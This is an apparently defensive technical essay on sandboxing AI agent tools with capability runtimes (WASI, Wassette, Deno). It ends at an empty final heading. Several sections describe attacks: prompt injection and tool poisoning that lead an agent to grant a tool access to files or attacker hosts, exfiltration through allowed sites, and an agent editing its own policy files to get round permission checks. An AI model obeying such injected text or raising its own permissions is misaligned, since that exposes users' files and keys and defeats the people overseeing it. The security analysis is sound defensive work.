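# Capability-based runtimes for AI agent tools and model-written code

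## Capabilities, ambient authority and the code that agents run

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows the developer Simon Willison in defining an AI agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The tools are programs that, for example, search the web, fill in a spreadsheet or commit changes to a code repository. Many agents also write and run short programs of their own. A capability-based runtime starts all this code with no access to files, network or passwords. The code can then use only what its host (the trusted program that started it) hands over.

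On Linux or Windows, a process ordinarily inherits the permissions of the user who started it, whatever its job. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses the card game Solitaire to show how odd this is. The game needs only a window, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for saved games, yet it can read all of the player's email and sell it without breaking any of the system's rules. Most agent tools today also run with all of their user's permissions.

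Agents mostly find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Programs called MCP servers provide the tools, and many of them run on the user's own machine. According to the protocol's *Security Best Practices*, these local servers have the same privileges as the application that launches them. The document gives the example of a start-up command that installs a package and then sends the user's private SSH key (the file that logs the user in to other machines) to an outside address. This attack works without a software flaw if the user runs the command.

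### Hostile tools and unreliable programs

Agents run third-party tools and code that the model writes, and the two go wrong for different reasons. Some third-party tools are malicious. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, lets users install "skills", which are written instructions that sometimes come with programs attached. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of such skills, their code runs with the agent's full system permissions and can reach API keys, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) sorts 82 skills that hid a payload behind a harmless description, of which 35 stole credentials and 34 installed malicious software. Scanning skills before installation is not yet reliable. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that three security scanners disagreed on 38% of the skills that all three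 covered (23,702 of 61,990).

Code written by a model can be wrong even though it has no malicious author, and an attacker can steer it through prompt injection, which is text that makes an agent reading it follow the attacker's instructions. More of this code is running as agents adopt code mode, in which the model writes one program that calls several tools instead of calling them one at a time.

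Researchers differ on how far to distrust the model. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, assumes that tools may be malicious or compromised but that the model is merely error-prone. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted, much as an operating system has to stay secure when one of its users falls for a phishing email. The choice hardly matters for confining a program, because a sandbox works the same way whatever the reason for the bad code, but it matters a good deal for granting access. An error-prone model's request for a file is some evidence that the task needs the file, but the request is very weak evidence if an attacker may be steering the model. The stricter assumption seems better to design for, since Wu and colleagues also accept that injected text can steer an honest agent.

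A runtime has to protect files, secrets, network access and the host process. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists environment variables, configuration files, program memory and the operating system's credential stores as places where secrets are kept. Code with network access can send data out, and it can also reach services on the local network or the internal address where cloud providers give credentials to the machines they rent out. The host process must be protected because it usually has all the access that the sandboxed code lacks.

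Capabilities help least with the last of these, memory and processor time. Code can run an endless loop without access to anything, so the host has to set a limit. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance document from the US National Security Agency, lists recursive requests and legitimate but overly complex tasks among the ways to exhaust a server.

### A path or a handle

Suppose an agent calls a grammar checker on a letter that belongs to a user, Ana. In the common design, the checker receives the path `/home/ana/letters/bank.txt` as text and opens the file with its own rights. Ana might name any of her files, so the checker needs the right to read all of them. Now suppose the agent reads a web page with injected instructions and requests a grammar check of `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa`. The checker, working as designed, opens Ana's private key and returns its contents.

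In the other design, the host opens the letter and passes the checker a handle to that one file. The checker can read the letter through the handle but cannot open anything else. It treats any file path in its input as text to check for grammar.

Miller and Shapiro draw the same contrast with two Unix commands that both copy a file. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two names to the program, which has to be able to open whatever the user could have named. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` the user's shell opens both files first, and `cat` needs only the two open files. (On an ordinary Unix system `cat` still runs with all the user's rights. It just has no use for them.)

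The open handle is a capability: a reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. The checker that opens files by path relies on ambient authority, the access that a program has merely because of the user or process it runs as. An access control list, kept at the resource or in the host, usually determines this access by recording who may do what to the resource. Miller, Yee and Shapiro point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* that in practice "who" means a user account, because nobody can keep a list up to date for every running program. So the list can't separate the grammar checker's access from that of Ana's mail program, since both run under her account. Linux uses the word "capability" for something else, a fixed set of flags on a process, each granting a power such as changing the owner of any file on the system.

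A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its home directory, which held its usage statistics and also the billing file. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

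According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them, but soon found that some programs needed more than two sources of authority. When Hardy last counted, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user who was not allowed to write to the billing file would have no reference to that file to give the compiler.

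The same mistake appears in agent tools. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, the version-control system. The tool that prepares files for a commit accepted a path outside the repository, and a second tool then displayed the prepared changes, including the contents of the outside file. Two calls that looked harmless could together expose a user's credentials. Asking the user to approve each call does not fix this, because approval does not limit which files the server process then opens.

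Huang and colleagues catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries and confirmed 150 vulnerable cases of this sort. In each case, they planted a fake credential outside the files the tool needed, and an attack returned it. When they ran the tool in a sandbox that allowed access only to the files it needed, a legitimate call still worked but the attack failed. The 150 cases don't show how common the flaw is, because the researchers tested only candidates that had passed several filters. Each test also begins when the agent makes the harmful call, so it measures what the tool can reach but not how often agents are tricked into making such calls. The results are still good evidence that many tools have far more access than they need.

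One repair is to check the path before opening it, but such checks are easy to get wrong. MCP's Filesystem server checked whether each path began with the allowed directory's path, so it also allowed access to sibling directories whose names began with the same letters. In Ana's case, permission for `/home/ana/letters` would also have given access to `/home/ana/letters-private`.

Attenuation, which helps make capabilities practical, means passing on a narrower form of a capability, such as a handle that allows its holder to read a letter but not change it. The NSA's guidance gives an example of what can happen without attenuation. The GitHub server for MCP received blanket access to a user's repositories, so a malicious tool could copy text from a private repository into a public one. Limiting the server to a single repository would have prevented this.

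Revocation means taking back a capability after granting it. The standard technique, which Miller and Shapiro credit to David Redell's 1974 work, is a forwarder, a small object that passes every request on to the file. The host gives the checker a reference to the forwarder and keeps a switch that disables it. When the host flips the switch, the forwarder drops its reference to the file, and the checker loses access, along with anyone to whom it passed the reference. Revocation cannot take back text that the checker has already read.

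Using a handle also leaves open the question of who chooses the file. If the host opens whatever path the model names, the model can name Ana's private key, and the checker will receive a valid handle to it. The host is then the confused deputy. Handles prevent this only if the host lets Ana choose the file, or limits the model to files that she has already handed over.

Indirect effects are harder to control. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program can use directly, from authority, which also covers what it can bring about through others. A checker without network access still returns text to the agent, and the agent may have a mail tool. If the "corrections" contain injected instructions and the model follows them, the agent emails the letter out. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) makes the general point that sandboxing limits which resources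 code can access but cannot control where data flows within the permitted operations.

### How WASI hands over a directory

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format whose programs can access only their own memory and the functions the host gives them, called host functions. Without host functions, a WebAssembly program can only calculate. WASI is the standard set of interfaces through which these programs access files, network connections, clocks and other host resources. According to WASI's *Security* page, code under WASI starts with no ambient authority.

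To give Ana's grammar checker access to her letters, the host opens the directory `/home/ana/letters` before starting the checker and records it in a table outside the checker's memory. The checker receives only the number of the table entry, such as 3. Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime, lets the host mark each directory it opens this way as read-only or read-write, which is a simple form of attenuation.

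The program's author can still write ordinary code that opens files by path. Voigt explains that a library inside the program keeps a map from directory paths to table numbers. When the program calls `open`, the library finds the matching directory and sends its number with the request. The host then looks for `bank.txt` inside entry 3. The library finds no match for Ana's SSH key. A hostile program can bypass the library and make up a number, but WASI's *Additional background on Capabilities* explains that the table entries are the actual capabilities, and inventing a number does not create an entry. Unix also numbers its open files, but a Unix process can normally request any file on the system by name, and WASI's designers set out to exclude requests based on a name alone.

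This grant is broader than the single handle in the example, because the checker can read every letter in the directory. To limit access to one letter, the host can put that letter alone in a directory or pass its text through standard input, as the shell does for `cat`.

WASI's three versions differ in where they grant access. In the first, a program imports general-purpose file functions, and what they can reach depends on what the host opened at start-up, so a reviewer can't learn much about the program's access by inspecting it. The second version uses components, which are WebAssembly programs packaged with typed descriptions of their imports and exports. Files, network and clocks are separate imports, so a reviewer can see before running a grammar checker that it imports network functions, and question why it needs them. The host still decides which directories or websites a component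 can reach.

The third version keeps this scheme but no longer requires a program to pass a network handle with each operation. The host still grants or refuses network access for the component as a whole, but any code inside a component with access can open a connection without holding a reference. This looks like a small step back towards ambient authority for the sake of convenience.

### Isolation and authority

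Isolation keeps code from breaking out of its sandbox, while authority is the access the host gives that code. A runtime can be good at one and poor at the other, but product descriptions often fail to distinguish them.

Several techniques provide isolation. Containers keep programs apart but share the host operating system's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel endangers all of them. A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel. An isolate is a separate instance of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, with its own memory. Many isolates can share one process, so each uses few resources, but only the engine separates them. WebAssembly programs also usually run inside the process of the application that hosts them. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) calls WebAssembly's isolation "bulletproof", which is too strong, because a flaw in the runtime that enforces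 the isolation can break it.

None of these techniques determines what a program is allowed to access. If the grammar checker runs in a microVM with Ana's home directory attached and network access, it can steal her SSH key without attacking the virtual machine. Huang and colleagues note that running a tool in a separate process does not by itself restrict its access to files. Some coding agents do start with limited access. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), OpenAI's Codex by default runs each task in a container without access to the host's files or network, and Anthropic's Claude Code can only read until the user authorises a write.

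The opposite combination, narrow permissions with weak isolation, is no better. WASI's documentation claims an advantage over typical process isolation because WASI's limits apply regardless of what the host process is allowed to do. That is true of the authority granted to the code, but code that escapes through a bug in the runtime ends up inside the host process with all of the host's access. Pirch and colleagues add that a sandbox protects only if every relevant effect passes through it, so a single route to an unrestricted shell defeats it. In all four widely used agents they examined, the file-access check ran at the same privilege level as input processing.

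Runtimes for agent code therefore differ along six lines.

- What can the code name? It may be able to name any path or web address and have a check refuse some of them, or it may have no way to refer to anything beyond what it received.
- Who grants access? It could be the tool's author, the developer of the agent, the user or the model. Users are no sure answer: in a study with 205 participants, Wu and colleagues found that people often granted too much or too little. Their system for predicting a user's decisions was right 85.1% of the time, so about one decision in seven was wrong.
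- How fine is the grant? "Network access" and "read access to this one repository" are both grants, and a great deal of harm fits between them.
- Can the host withdraw access while the code is running, or only by stopping it?
- Where do secrets live? If an API key sits in the sandbox, the code can leak it. The host can instead pass in a binding, an object that gives access to one service without revealing its credentials, or use credential injection, which adds the secret to a request after the request has left the sandbox.
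- What stands behind the runtime if it has a bug? The NSA recommends operating-system controls such as seccomp or AppArmor around each tool, and a microVM can do the same job. With nothing there, one flaw in the engine hands over the host.

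## Wassette: WebAssembly components as agent tools

In August 2025 Microsoft released Wassette, an open-source program that runs agent tools as WebAssembly components. Wassette is an MCP server, so agents such as GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Gemini CLI can use it without modification. An agent starts only Wassette, rather than a separate server for each set of tools, and Wassette runs each tool in its own sandbox.

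Besides confining tools, Microsoft wanted to let agents acquire new ones. Its announcement describes "supply runs", in which an agent notices that it lacks a tool, finds one and installs it, with the user consenting at key moments. Such an agent is harder to contain than one with a fixed set of tools, and most of Wassette's weak points come from letting agents add tools this way.

### From registry to tool

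Wassette can load a component from a local file or from a container registry, an online service such as Docker Hub where developers already keep container images. A working group of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation defined a common format for storing WebAssembly programs in these registries, so developers don't need a new kind of registry for them, according to Microsoft's *Distributing WebAssembly components using OCI registries* (2024).

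In the announcement's simplest example, Copilot has access to the current date but not the time. The user asks it to load a time component and gives the component's registry address. Copilot displays the address, the user confirms it, and Copilot calls Wassette's `load-component` function. Wassette downloads the component and Wasmtime compiles it.

Wassette then reads the component's interface, which is written in WIT, a small language for listing functions and the types of their arguments and results. The time component exports one function, `get-current-time`, which takes no arguments and returns text. According to Microsoft's *Core Concepts*, Wassette turns every exported function into a separate MCP tool and translates its types into JSON Schema, the format MCP servers use to describe tools to agents. Component developers therefore write ordinary functions and Wassette handles the protocol,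 but anyone with an existing MCP server has to rewrite it as a component.

When Copilot calls the tool, Wassette builds a WASI environment from the component's policy and starts a fresh instance of the component with its own memory. It then runs the function and returns the result as JSON. A newly loaded component has an empty policy, so its environment contains very little. Docs.rs' *wasmtime-wasi 36.0.7* lists Wasmtime's defaults, under which a program has no environment variables or directories and cannot contact any network address. Clocks and random numbers are available by default, so the time component works without any grant.

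### Fetching one page

The announcement's second example needs network access. The user first turns off Copilot's built-in fetch and browser tools so that Copilot uses the new component. This step also matters for security, because Wassette restricts only the tools it runs. If Copilot keeps its own web tool, it can reach any site regardless of Wassette's policies.

The user then loads a fetch component and asks for a summary of a post on Microsoft's open-source blog. The component cannot reach any host yet, so Copilot calls another Wassette function, `grant-network-permission`, with the component's ID and the host name `opensource.microsoft.com`. Copilot displays the request, and the user approves it. Wassette adds the host to the component's policy file. Copilot then uses the fetch tool to get the text of the post and summarises it.

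If the component had tried to reach another host, Wasmtime would have blocked the request and returned an ordinary error. Models react to such errors differently, and the announcement warns that users may have to add "please fix the permission errors" to the prompt. Microsoft has since made the messages for blocked network requests clearer. A model that treats every refusal as a bug to fix is useful in this example, but risky when the refusal was correct.

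The grant covers one component and one host, which is far less than an ordinary MCP server can access but still more than the task needs. The user asked for one page, but the component can now send any request to any URL on that host. It also keeps this permission after the task, because Wassette stores policies on disk and restores them when it restarts.

### The policy file

Each component has its own policy, a short text file that Wassette keeps beside the component's binary. A policy for Ana's grammar checker, if the checker used an online dictionary, might look like this:

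```yaml
version: "1.0"
description: "Grammar checker"
permissions:
  storage:
    allow:
      - uri: "fs:///home/ana/letters/**"
        access: ["read"]
  network:
    allow:
      - host: "dictionary.example.com"
  environment:
    allow:
      - key: "DICTIONARY_API_KEY"
```

The storage entry lets the checker read everything under Ana's letters directory and write nothing. The network entry lists the one host the checker may contact, and the environment entry lists the one variable it may read. The checker can't access anything the file leaves out. Users rarely need to write this file by hand, because Wassette creates and updates it whenever someone grants or revokes a permission.

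Wassette enforces all three kinds of entry. Its handling of memory and processor time is less clear because the documentation is out of date. Microsoft's *Managing Permissions* still describes memory limits as a future feature, but the *Changelog* (2026) records that version 0.3.0, from October 2025, applies them to the running component. A user can, for example, cap a component at 512 megabytes with one command. The policy format also accepts a processor limit, but *Core Concepts* lists limits on processor time and running time as future work. A component with an endless loop may therefore run until someone stops it.

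Wassette's policy files are not signed. *Permission System Design* (Mossaka, 2025) lists signatures and checksums for policies as future work. Without them, Wassette can't tell a grant that Ana approved from a line that another program added to the file. Most programs on Ana's computer run under her account and can presumably write to the file.

### An access list on top of handles

*Core Concepts* calls Wassette's security model "capability-based". Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* uses the same label but then describes the model as "allow/deny lists" for file paths and network endpoints. The second description is more accurate, because each permission is a line in a policy file rather than a reference that the component holds. The policies amount to an access control list with components in place of user accounts.

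For files, Wassette enforces the list through real capabilities. It turns the policy into a template for the component's WASI environment, and the component receives handles to the listed directories. For network access, the component names a host as text instead of using a handle, and the runtime compares the name with the list.

Wassette loses less through this design than the theory might suggest. Each component has its own list, so the grammar checker and the mail tool can have quite different permissions. Ana can also read the lists. One command prints everything a component may access, and another removes all its access. It is much harder to find out what each program can reach in a system where programs pass references to each other freely.

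The main drawback is that permissions are granted to a component rather than to each call. Suppose Ana wants `bank.txt` checked. The agent sends the file's name as text, because MCP arguments are JSON and cannot carry an open handle, and the checker opens the file using its standing access to the whole directory. If injected instructions make the agent name a different letter, the checker reads that one instead. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, but it exposes only one directory instead of all of Ana's files.

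Standing grants also accumulate. The fetch component gains access to another host each time Ana asks about a new site, and after a few months it may have access to dozens. Every call can reach all of them, even if it needs only one. Ana can revoke access to the old hosts, but nothing in the design prompts her to.

Components cannot pass access to each other either. If the grammar checker needed a second component to convert a letter from another format, it could not pass on its handle to that letter. The second component would need an entry in its own policy, or the agent would have to relay the text. This seems a minor loss for small tools that each do one job. It would matter more if developers built large tools from many mutually untrusted components.

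### An agent that can make its own grants

Microsoft's *MCP Threat Model* (2025) says that Wassette treats the agent as untrusted and enforces permissions at a level "where the agent cannot interfere". Its example is a document with hidden instructions to read the system file `/etc/passwd` and post the contents to an attacker's website. Even if the agent obeys, the attack fails because the file component's policy does not include that path and the network component's does not include that site.

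The argument holds only as long as the policies stay the same, and the agent can change them. Microsoft's *Built-in Tools* lists twelve functions that Wassette offers to the agent by default, including functions for loading components and for granting access to storage, network hosts and environment variables. *Managing Permissions* recommends granting permissions by asking the agent in plain language. An attacker therefore only has to add to the hidden instructions, which can tell the agent to grant the file component access to `/etc`, grant the network component access to the attacker's site, and then read and send the file.

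A malicious component could make the request by itself. Wassette passes the comments in a component's interface file to the agent as tool descriptions. The author can put instructions to the model in those comments, which security researchers call tool poisoning. (In the threat model, "tool poisoning" instead means the corruption of a tool's inputs or surroundings.) The sandbox has no effect on these instructions because they work through the model, not the component's code. A grammar checker's description might include a claim that the tool needs read access to the user's home directory and an instruction to grant it before the first call. Legitimate tools need such grants too, so this would not look odd to the model.

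The agent's own application, such as Copilot in the fetch example, shows the dialog that asks the user to confirm a grant. Wassette's documented interface has no step for asking the user. Its grant function takes a component ID and a host name and returns a message that the grant succeeded. This makes Wassette a confused deputy, since it runs with Ana's permissions and opens a directory to a component because the agent requested it.

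The dialog works well in the fetch example because it shows Ana the host name from the address she has just typed. It might also work against a crude attack, since a request for access to an unknown site should make her suspicious. It works less well when a component has a legitimate use for files but requests access to a slightly larger directory than it needs, or when a long task produces dozens of requests. Wu and colleagues' study suggests that users would often misjudge such requests.

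Some applications also take the user out of the decision. According to Anthropic, a classifier decides most permission prompts in Claude Code's auto mode. A classifier may well catch a grant for an obviously hostile site, but the protection then depends on another model's judgement, which Wassette was supposed to make unnecessary.

In November 2025, Microsoft added the option `--disable-builtin-tools` as a remedy. When an administrator starts Wassette with this option, the agent loses access to all twelve built-in functions and can call only the loaded tools, while the administrator grants permissions from the command line. The threat model's claim is much closer to the truth in this mode. However, the option also removes the feature that the announcement advertised, because an agent without `load-component` cannot fetch new tools itself.

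An agent can still bypass Wassette's permission controls if it has a shell or file editor that runs under the user's account, as many coding agents do. It can use the command-line program to grant any permission, or edit the policy file directly. Microsoft has given agents an instruction file that emphasises the grant functions over manual editing of policies, presumably because some agents had been editing them. That file will not stop an agent that is following someone else's instructions. Running Wassette under a different account from the agent would help more, provided that the agent could not write to the policy files or start commands as that account.

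A possible compromise is for the agent to propose a grant and for Wassette to prompt the user for approval in a window or terminal that the agent cannot operate. This would keep most of the convenience and leave the decision to the user, but it would not stop users from approving too much.

### Keys and permitted hosts

Many tools need an API key, which Wassette passes to them as an environment variable. Microsoft's *Environment Variables* recommends storing the key with `wassette secret set` and granting the component access to that variable. Each component has its own store, which is better than one environment shared by all tools. But the component still receives the key itself, which credential injection avoids. A malicious weather tool can send the key to any host on its allowlist or include it in the forecast it returns to the agent.

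The store, which Microsoft describes as secure, is a YAML file whose permissions keep out other users of the machine but not an ordinary MCP server running under Ana's account. Wassette can also pass on variables it inherited from the terminal where it was started. If Ana had already set other keys there, such as those for her company's cloud account, an agent under an attacker's influence could grant the weather tool one of those as well, and the confirmation dialog would again be the only check.

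Limiting which network hosts a tool can contact works best when each allowed host does a single job. The FAQ gives the example of a fetch tool that can contact only a weather service. An attacker who took over this tool could still send data to the weather service, but would probably have no way to collect it there.

A component can still leak data through an allowed site if anyone can store data there. *Managing Permissions* has a reference list of commonly used domains that includes GitHub, Amazon's cloud storage and Microsoft's own Azure storage. A component with access to `api.github.com` could upload Ana's letters to the attacker's repository, using an access token that the attacker wrote into the component's code. The policy can't prevent this because it specifies the host but not the account, the repository or whether the component may read or write.

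Wildcards make the problem worse. An entry such as `*.s3.amazonaws.com` permits access to every storage bucket under that domain, and any Amazon customer can rent one. According to the threat model, network permissions name individual hosts rather than wildcards, but *Managing Permissions* documents the wildcard syntax and uses it for many of its suggested domains. It also tells users to grant only the domains a component needs, and it labels a wildcard entry "too broad".

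Other claims in the threat model are too strong. It calls accidental over-granting "impossible", although Microsoft's own guide warns against a policy that opens the entire file system. It also claims that domain limits prevent DNS poisoning, in which an attacker makes a genuine host name lead to the attacker's server. A list of permitted names cannot detect this, because the name in the request does not change. The certificate check in an encrypted connection protects against this attack.

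### Signatures and versions

A policy restricts a component regardless of who wrote it, but Ana would still like to know whose code she is running. In the threat model, local files are the most trusted source, followed by registries and then plain web downloads. Registries rank above web downloads because they use content addressing, in which a file's identifier is a digest computed from its bytes, so any change to the file also changes the digest.

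Most people load components by a tag, such as `latest`, and a publisher can move a tag to a new file at any time. Microsoft's *Publishing Wasm Components to OCI Registries* advises authors to always add specific version numbers, but the examples for users mostly load `latest`. Suppose Ana has granted the grammar checker access to her letters, and an attacker takes over its author's account and publishes a hostile version under the same tag. If the new version keeps the permissions stored under the old component's ID, it can read the letters from its first call, and Ana sees no new dialog.

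Signatures can help with this. Cosign, a tool from the Sigstore project, can sign anything in a registry, and Sigstore's *Signing Other Types* includes WebAssembly among its examples. Microsoft added signing for components in registries in version 0.3.0 and recommends that other authors sign theirs. Wassette does not yet check signatures when it loads components. Microsoft's *What is Wassette?* lists signature verification among the architecture's goals, but the loading sequence in the same manual goes from download to compilation without it. Until Wassette adds this check, a signature protects only users who verify it themselves.

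Even a verified signature shows only who published a component. According to the threat model, someone with a compromised developer account can publish a malicious component with a valid signature. Microsoft also maintains a list of known components for agents to search. Since November 2025, an automatic test has checked that every new or changed entry loads. The test finds broken addresses but doesn't check what the components do. When an agent picks its own tools, nearly all the protection therefore comes from the policy.

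### Releases and adoption

Development was quick at first and then slowed. Microsoft's *Releases* lists seven versions between 4 August 2025 and 4 February 2026. The last, version 0.4.0, improved component search, added detailed logs of every tool call and let administrators set up several components from one file. It was still the latest version on 20 June 2026, according to GitPedia's *Wassette*, a page generated from the project's repository.

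The project has attracted some interest but shows few signs of wide use. Ecosyste.ms' *Wassette*, a record of the repository from late January 2026, lists 817 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), 56 copies by other developers and 66 open issues. By May the repository had 880 stars. MoonBit, a programming-language project outside Microsoft, has published a tutorial on building a weather tool for Wassette.

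Microsoft's guidance on using Wassette in production is mixed. In the FAQ, Microsoft answers a question about production use by saying that it uses Wassette itself, and it advises readers to test thoroughly and review the security model. But in June 2026 the repository's front page still warned that the software was in early development and "not production ready yet".

The warning is also sensible because Wassette runs components inside its own process, and in November 2025 Microsoft had to update Wasmtime to fix a vulnerability in the code that connects components to their host. Microsoft also documents how to run Wassette inside a Docker container, which puts a second barrier between a hostile component and Ana's files. This would help only if Ana mounted just the letters directory in the container.

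## Deno and Node.js: permission flags on a JavaScript process

Wassette runs only tools built as WebAssembly components. But many agent tools are ordinary JavaScript programs, which a developer can restrict with little or no rewriting by starting them under Deno or Node.js with permission flags. Ryan Dahl created both runtimes, which run JavaScript outside the browser. Node.js is older and far more widely used, while Deno is stricter because it denies access by default.

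### What one Deno command permits

JavaScript itself cannot open a file or a network connection. A program has to call functions that the runtime provides, and Deno checks these calls against a list of permissions. According to Deno's *Security and permissions*, a program started without flags cannot read or write arbitrary files, use the network, see environment variables or start other programs.

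Suppose Ana's grammar checker is a JavaScript program that needs her letters, an online dictionary and the dictionary's API key. The agent's host could start it like this:

```sh
deno run --no-prompt --cached-only --frozen \
  --v8-flags=--max-heap-size=256 \
  --allow-read=/home/ana/letters \
  --allow-net=dictionary.example.com:443 \
  --allow-env=DICTIONARY_API_KEY \
  checker.ts
```

- `--no-prompt` makes Deno refuse anything outside the list with an error. Without this flag, a checker running in a terminal would pause and ask Ana for permission.
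- `--cached-only` and `--frozen` limit the checker to modules that are already on the machine and recorded in a lockfile. By default, a program can import any package from npm, the main JavaScript registry, without network permission. That is a lot of freedom for code that a model has just written.
- `--v8-flags=--max-heap-size=256` caps the memory for JavaScript objects at 256 megabytes.
- `--allow-read` covers the letters directory and everything below it.
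- `--allow-net` covers one host on one port. According to Deno's *Permissions*, subdomains need their own entry or a wildcard. The checker can still send anything it likes to that host.
- `--allow-env` lets the checker read and change one variable. As in Wassette, the tool holds the key itself.

The command has no flag for writing files, starting programs or loading native libraries, so the checker can do none of these.

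A permission flag without a value grants access to everything in its category, and the value is easy to leave out. Willison, in *Running Python code in a Pyodide sandbox via Deno*, began with a bare `--allow-read`, noticed that it exposed every file on the machine, and narrowed it to one script and one cache folder. AlHamdan and Staicu (2025), in *Welcome to Jurassic Park*, analysed the 5,400 packages in Deno's main registry and found that package authors tended to recommend broad permissions over narrow ones. The two researchers also found in tests that broad read access exposed environment variables through the operating system's files, and that broad write access let a program run any code by editing start-up scripts. Deno now requires separate permission for the files that hold environment variables.

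AlHamdan and Staicu blamed the habit partly on long command lines. Deno 2.5, from September 2025, lets developers save named sets of permissions in a configuration file, which should help. But Deno 2.6 later introduced the `dx` command, which runs packages straight from npm and grants every permission unless the user passes a permission flag. Developers often start MCP servers with npm's equivalent command, so someone who switches to `dx` expecting a sandbox won't get one by default.

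tty5.dev's *I’m not a fan of Deno’s security model* points out that Deno prints its permission prompts in the same terminal that the program writes to, so a hostile program can disguise or hide them. MacWright (2026), in *I was a fan of Deno's security model*, replies that prompts are for finding out which permissions a program needs, which the developer then writes into its configuration. `--no-prompt` is the obvious choice for agents, since often nobody is watching the terminal.

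### Dependencies and neighbours

Deno gives all code on a thread the same permissions. If the grammar checker imports a library that counts syllables, the library can also read Ana's letters and send them to the dictionary's host. Programs often contain more imported code than their developers realise. When AlHamdan and Staicu imported a single storage package, Deno made 114 network requests to four domains to fetch the package's dependencies.

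The same rule applies to tools that share a process. Suppose the host loads the grammar checker and a mail tool into one Deno program. The checker needs to read Ana's letters and the mail tool needs to connect to a mail server, so the program gets both permissions, which also lets the checker send mail and the mail tool read the letters. No combination of flags can limit the checker to reading letters and the mail tool to sending mail.

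A Deno program can start a Web Worker, which runs on its own thread, with fewer permissions than the main program. Each of the two tools could run in its own worker and exchange messages with the main thread. This separation is only partial, because the main program still has all the permissions and a bug in the JavaScript engine would affect everything in the process.

### Programs that run outside the limits

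Deno's checks apply only to JavaScript calls. A program with `--allow-run` can start other programs, which run with all of the user's access. Deno's documentation specifically warns about `--allow-run=deno`, because a restricted script could use it to start a second copy of Deno with every permission. Native libraries, which need `--allow-ffi`, also bypass the checks because their machine code can call the operating system directly. Deno advises treating each flag as equivalent to granting every permission.

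Restricting `--allow-run` to one named program helps less than it seems to. As tty5.dev explains, the script controls much of the environment in which that program starts, and most programs, such as text editors, have settings that can make them run other code. Deno has blocked some specific ways of doing this, but the general problem remains. It is serious for coding agents, which constantly need Git, compilers and test runners.

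Sandboxes that the operating system enforces don't have this gap. According to Claude Code Docs' *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox around Claude Code's shell commands also covers the processes those commands start. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes file and network limits for the commands Codex runs on macOS, Linux and Windows. But Claude Code's sandbox does not cover MCP servers, so an MCP server written in JavaScript is a good candidate for Deno's flags.

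### Memory, processor time and disk

None of the permission flags limits memory or processor time. The heap limit in the command above covers only the JavaScript heap, which excludes large binary buffers and WebAssembly memory. For untrusted code, Deno recommends operating-system controls such as cgroups, a Linux feature that caps the resources a group of processes can use.

Ana can easily use cgroups on her own Linux machine, but they are often unavailable on rented servers. Most hosting providers run customers' programs inside Docker containers, where cgroups work only if the provider starts the container with extra privileges. Val Town, where MacWright worked, runs its users' JavaScript and repeatedly considered adding cgroups. Even without cgroups, the host can stop a process that runs too long.

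Similarly, Deno's built-in storage functions can write to disk without `--allow-write`, so a program can fill the disk. The stored data survives between runs of the same application, so if Ana lets the checker read a letter on Monday and removes the permission on Tuesday, the checker may still have a copy.

### Why the flags are not capabilities

Deno's permission flags are an access control list attached to a process, although Deno calls its error for a refused operation `NotCapable`. The checker can pass any path to Deno, which compares it with the list. No value in the program represents the right to read a letter, so one function cannot pass that right to another or narrow it first. A function that receives the text `/home/ana/letters/bank.txt` gains no access, because it could already read the whole directory. The checker can therefore still become a confused deputy, as in Wassette.

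Deno works from names throughout, whereas Wassette turns its file entries into directory handles. Working from names allows mistakes between checking a name and using it. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-49859*, Deno versions before 2.8.1 checked a host's name against the denied addresses but did not check the address the name resolved to. OSV's *Deno Permission Bypass via Unicode Normalization Mismatch on macOS (APFS)* (2026) describes a flaw, fixed in version 2.7.14, that let a program reach a forbidden file by spelling its name differently.

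Both flaws affected `--deny` flags, which make exceptions to a broad grant. A narrow `--allow` flag is safer against spelling tricks, because a name that doesn't match gets no access.

Symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, bypass both kinds of flag. Deno checks a link's location but not its target. It restricts the creation of new links, but a program can still follow existing ones out of a permitted directory, except those that lead to certain system files. A code repository can contain symbolic links, so a host should check for them in anything an agent downloads.

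For finer control, Deno can send every permission check to a separate program, called a permission broker, which answers "allow" or "deny". The broker replaces the flags, and Deno stops the process if the connection fails. With a broker, Ana's host could allow `bank.txt` for one call and refuse it for the next, which the flags cannot do. But each request contains only the process number, the type of permission, the name of the resource and some bookkeeping data, so the broker can't determine whether the checker or its syllable library requested the file.

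The host can also avoid file permissions altogether:

```sh
deno run --no-prompt checker.ts < /home/ana/letters/bank.txt
```

Here the shell opens the letter and passes the checker an open handle, as it does for `cat`. Reading standard input needs no permission, so the checker can read this letter but none of Ana's other files. The handle is a real capability, and this approach works well for tools that need a single input.

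### Node.js as a seat belt

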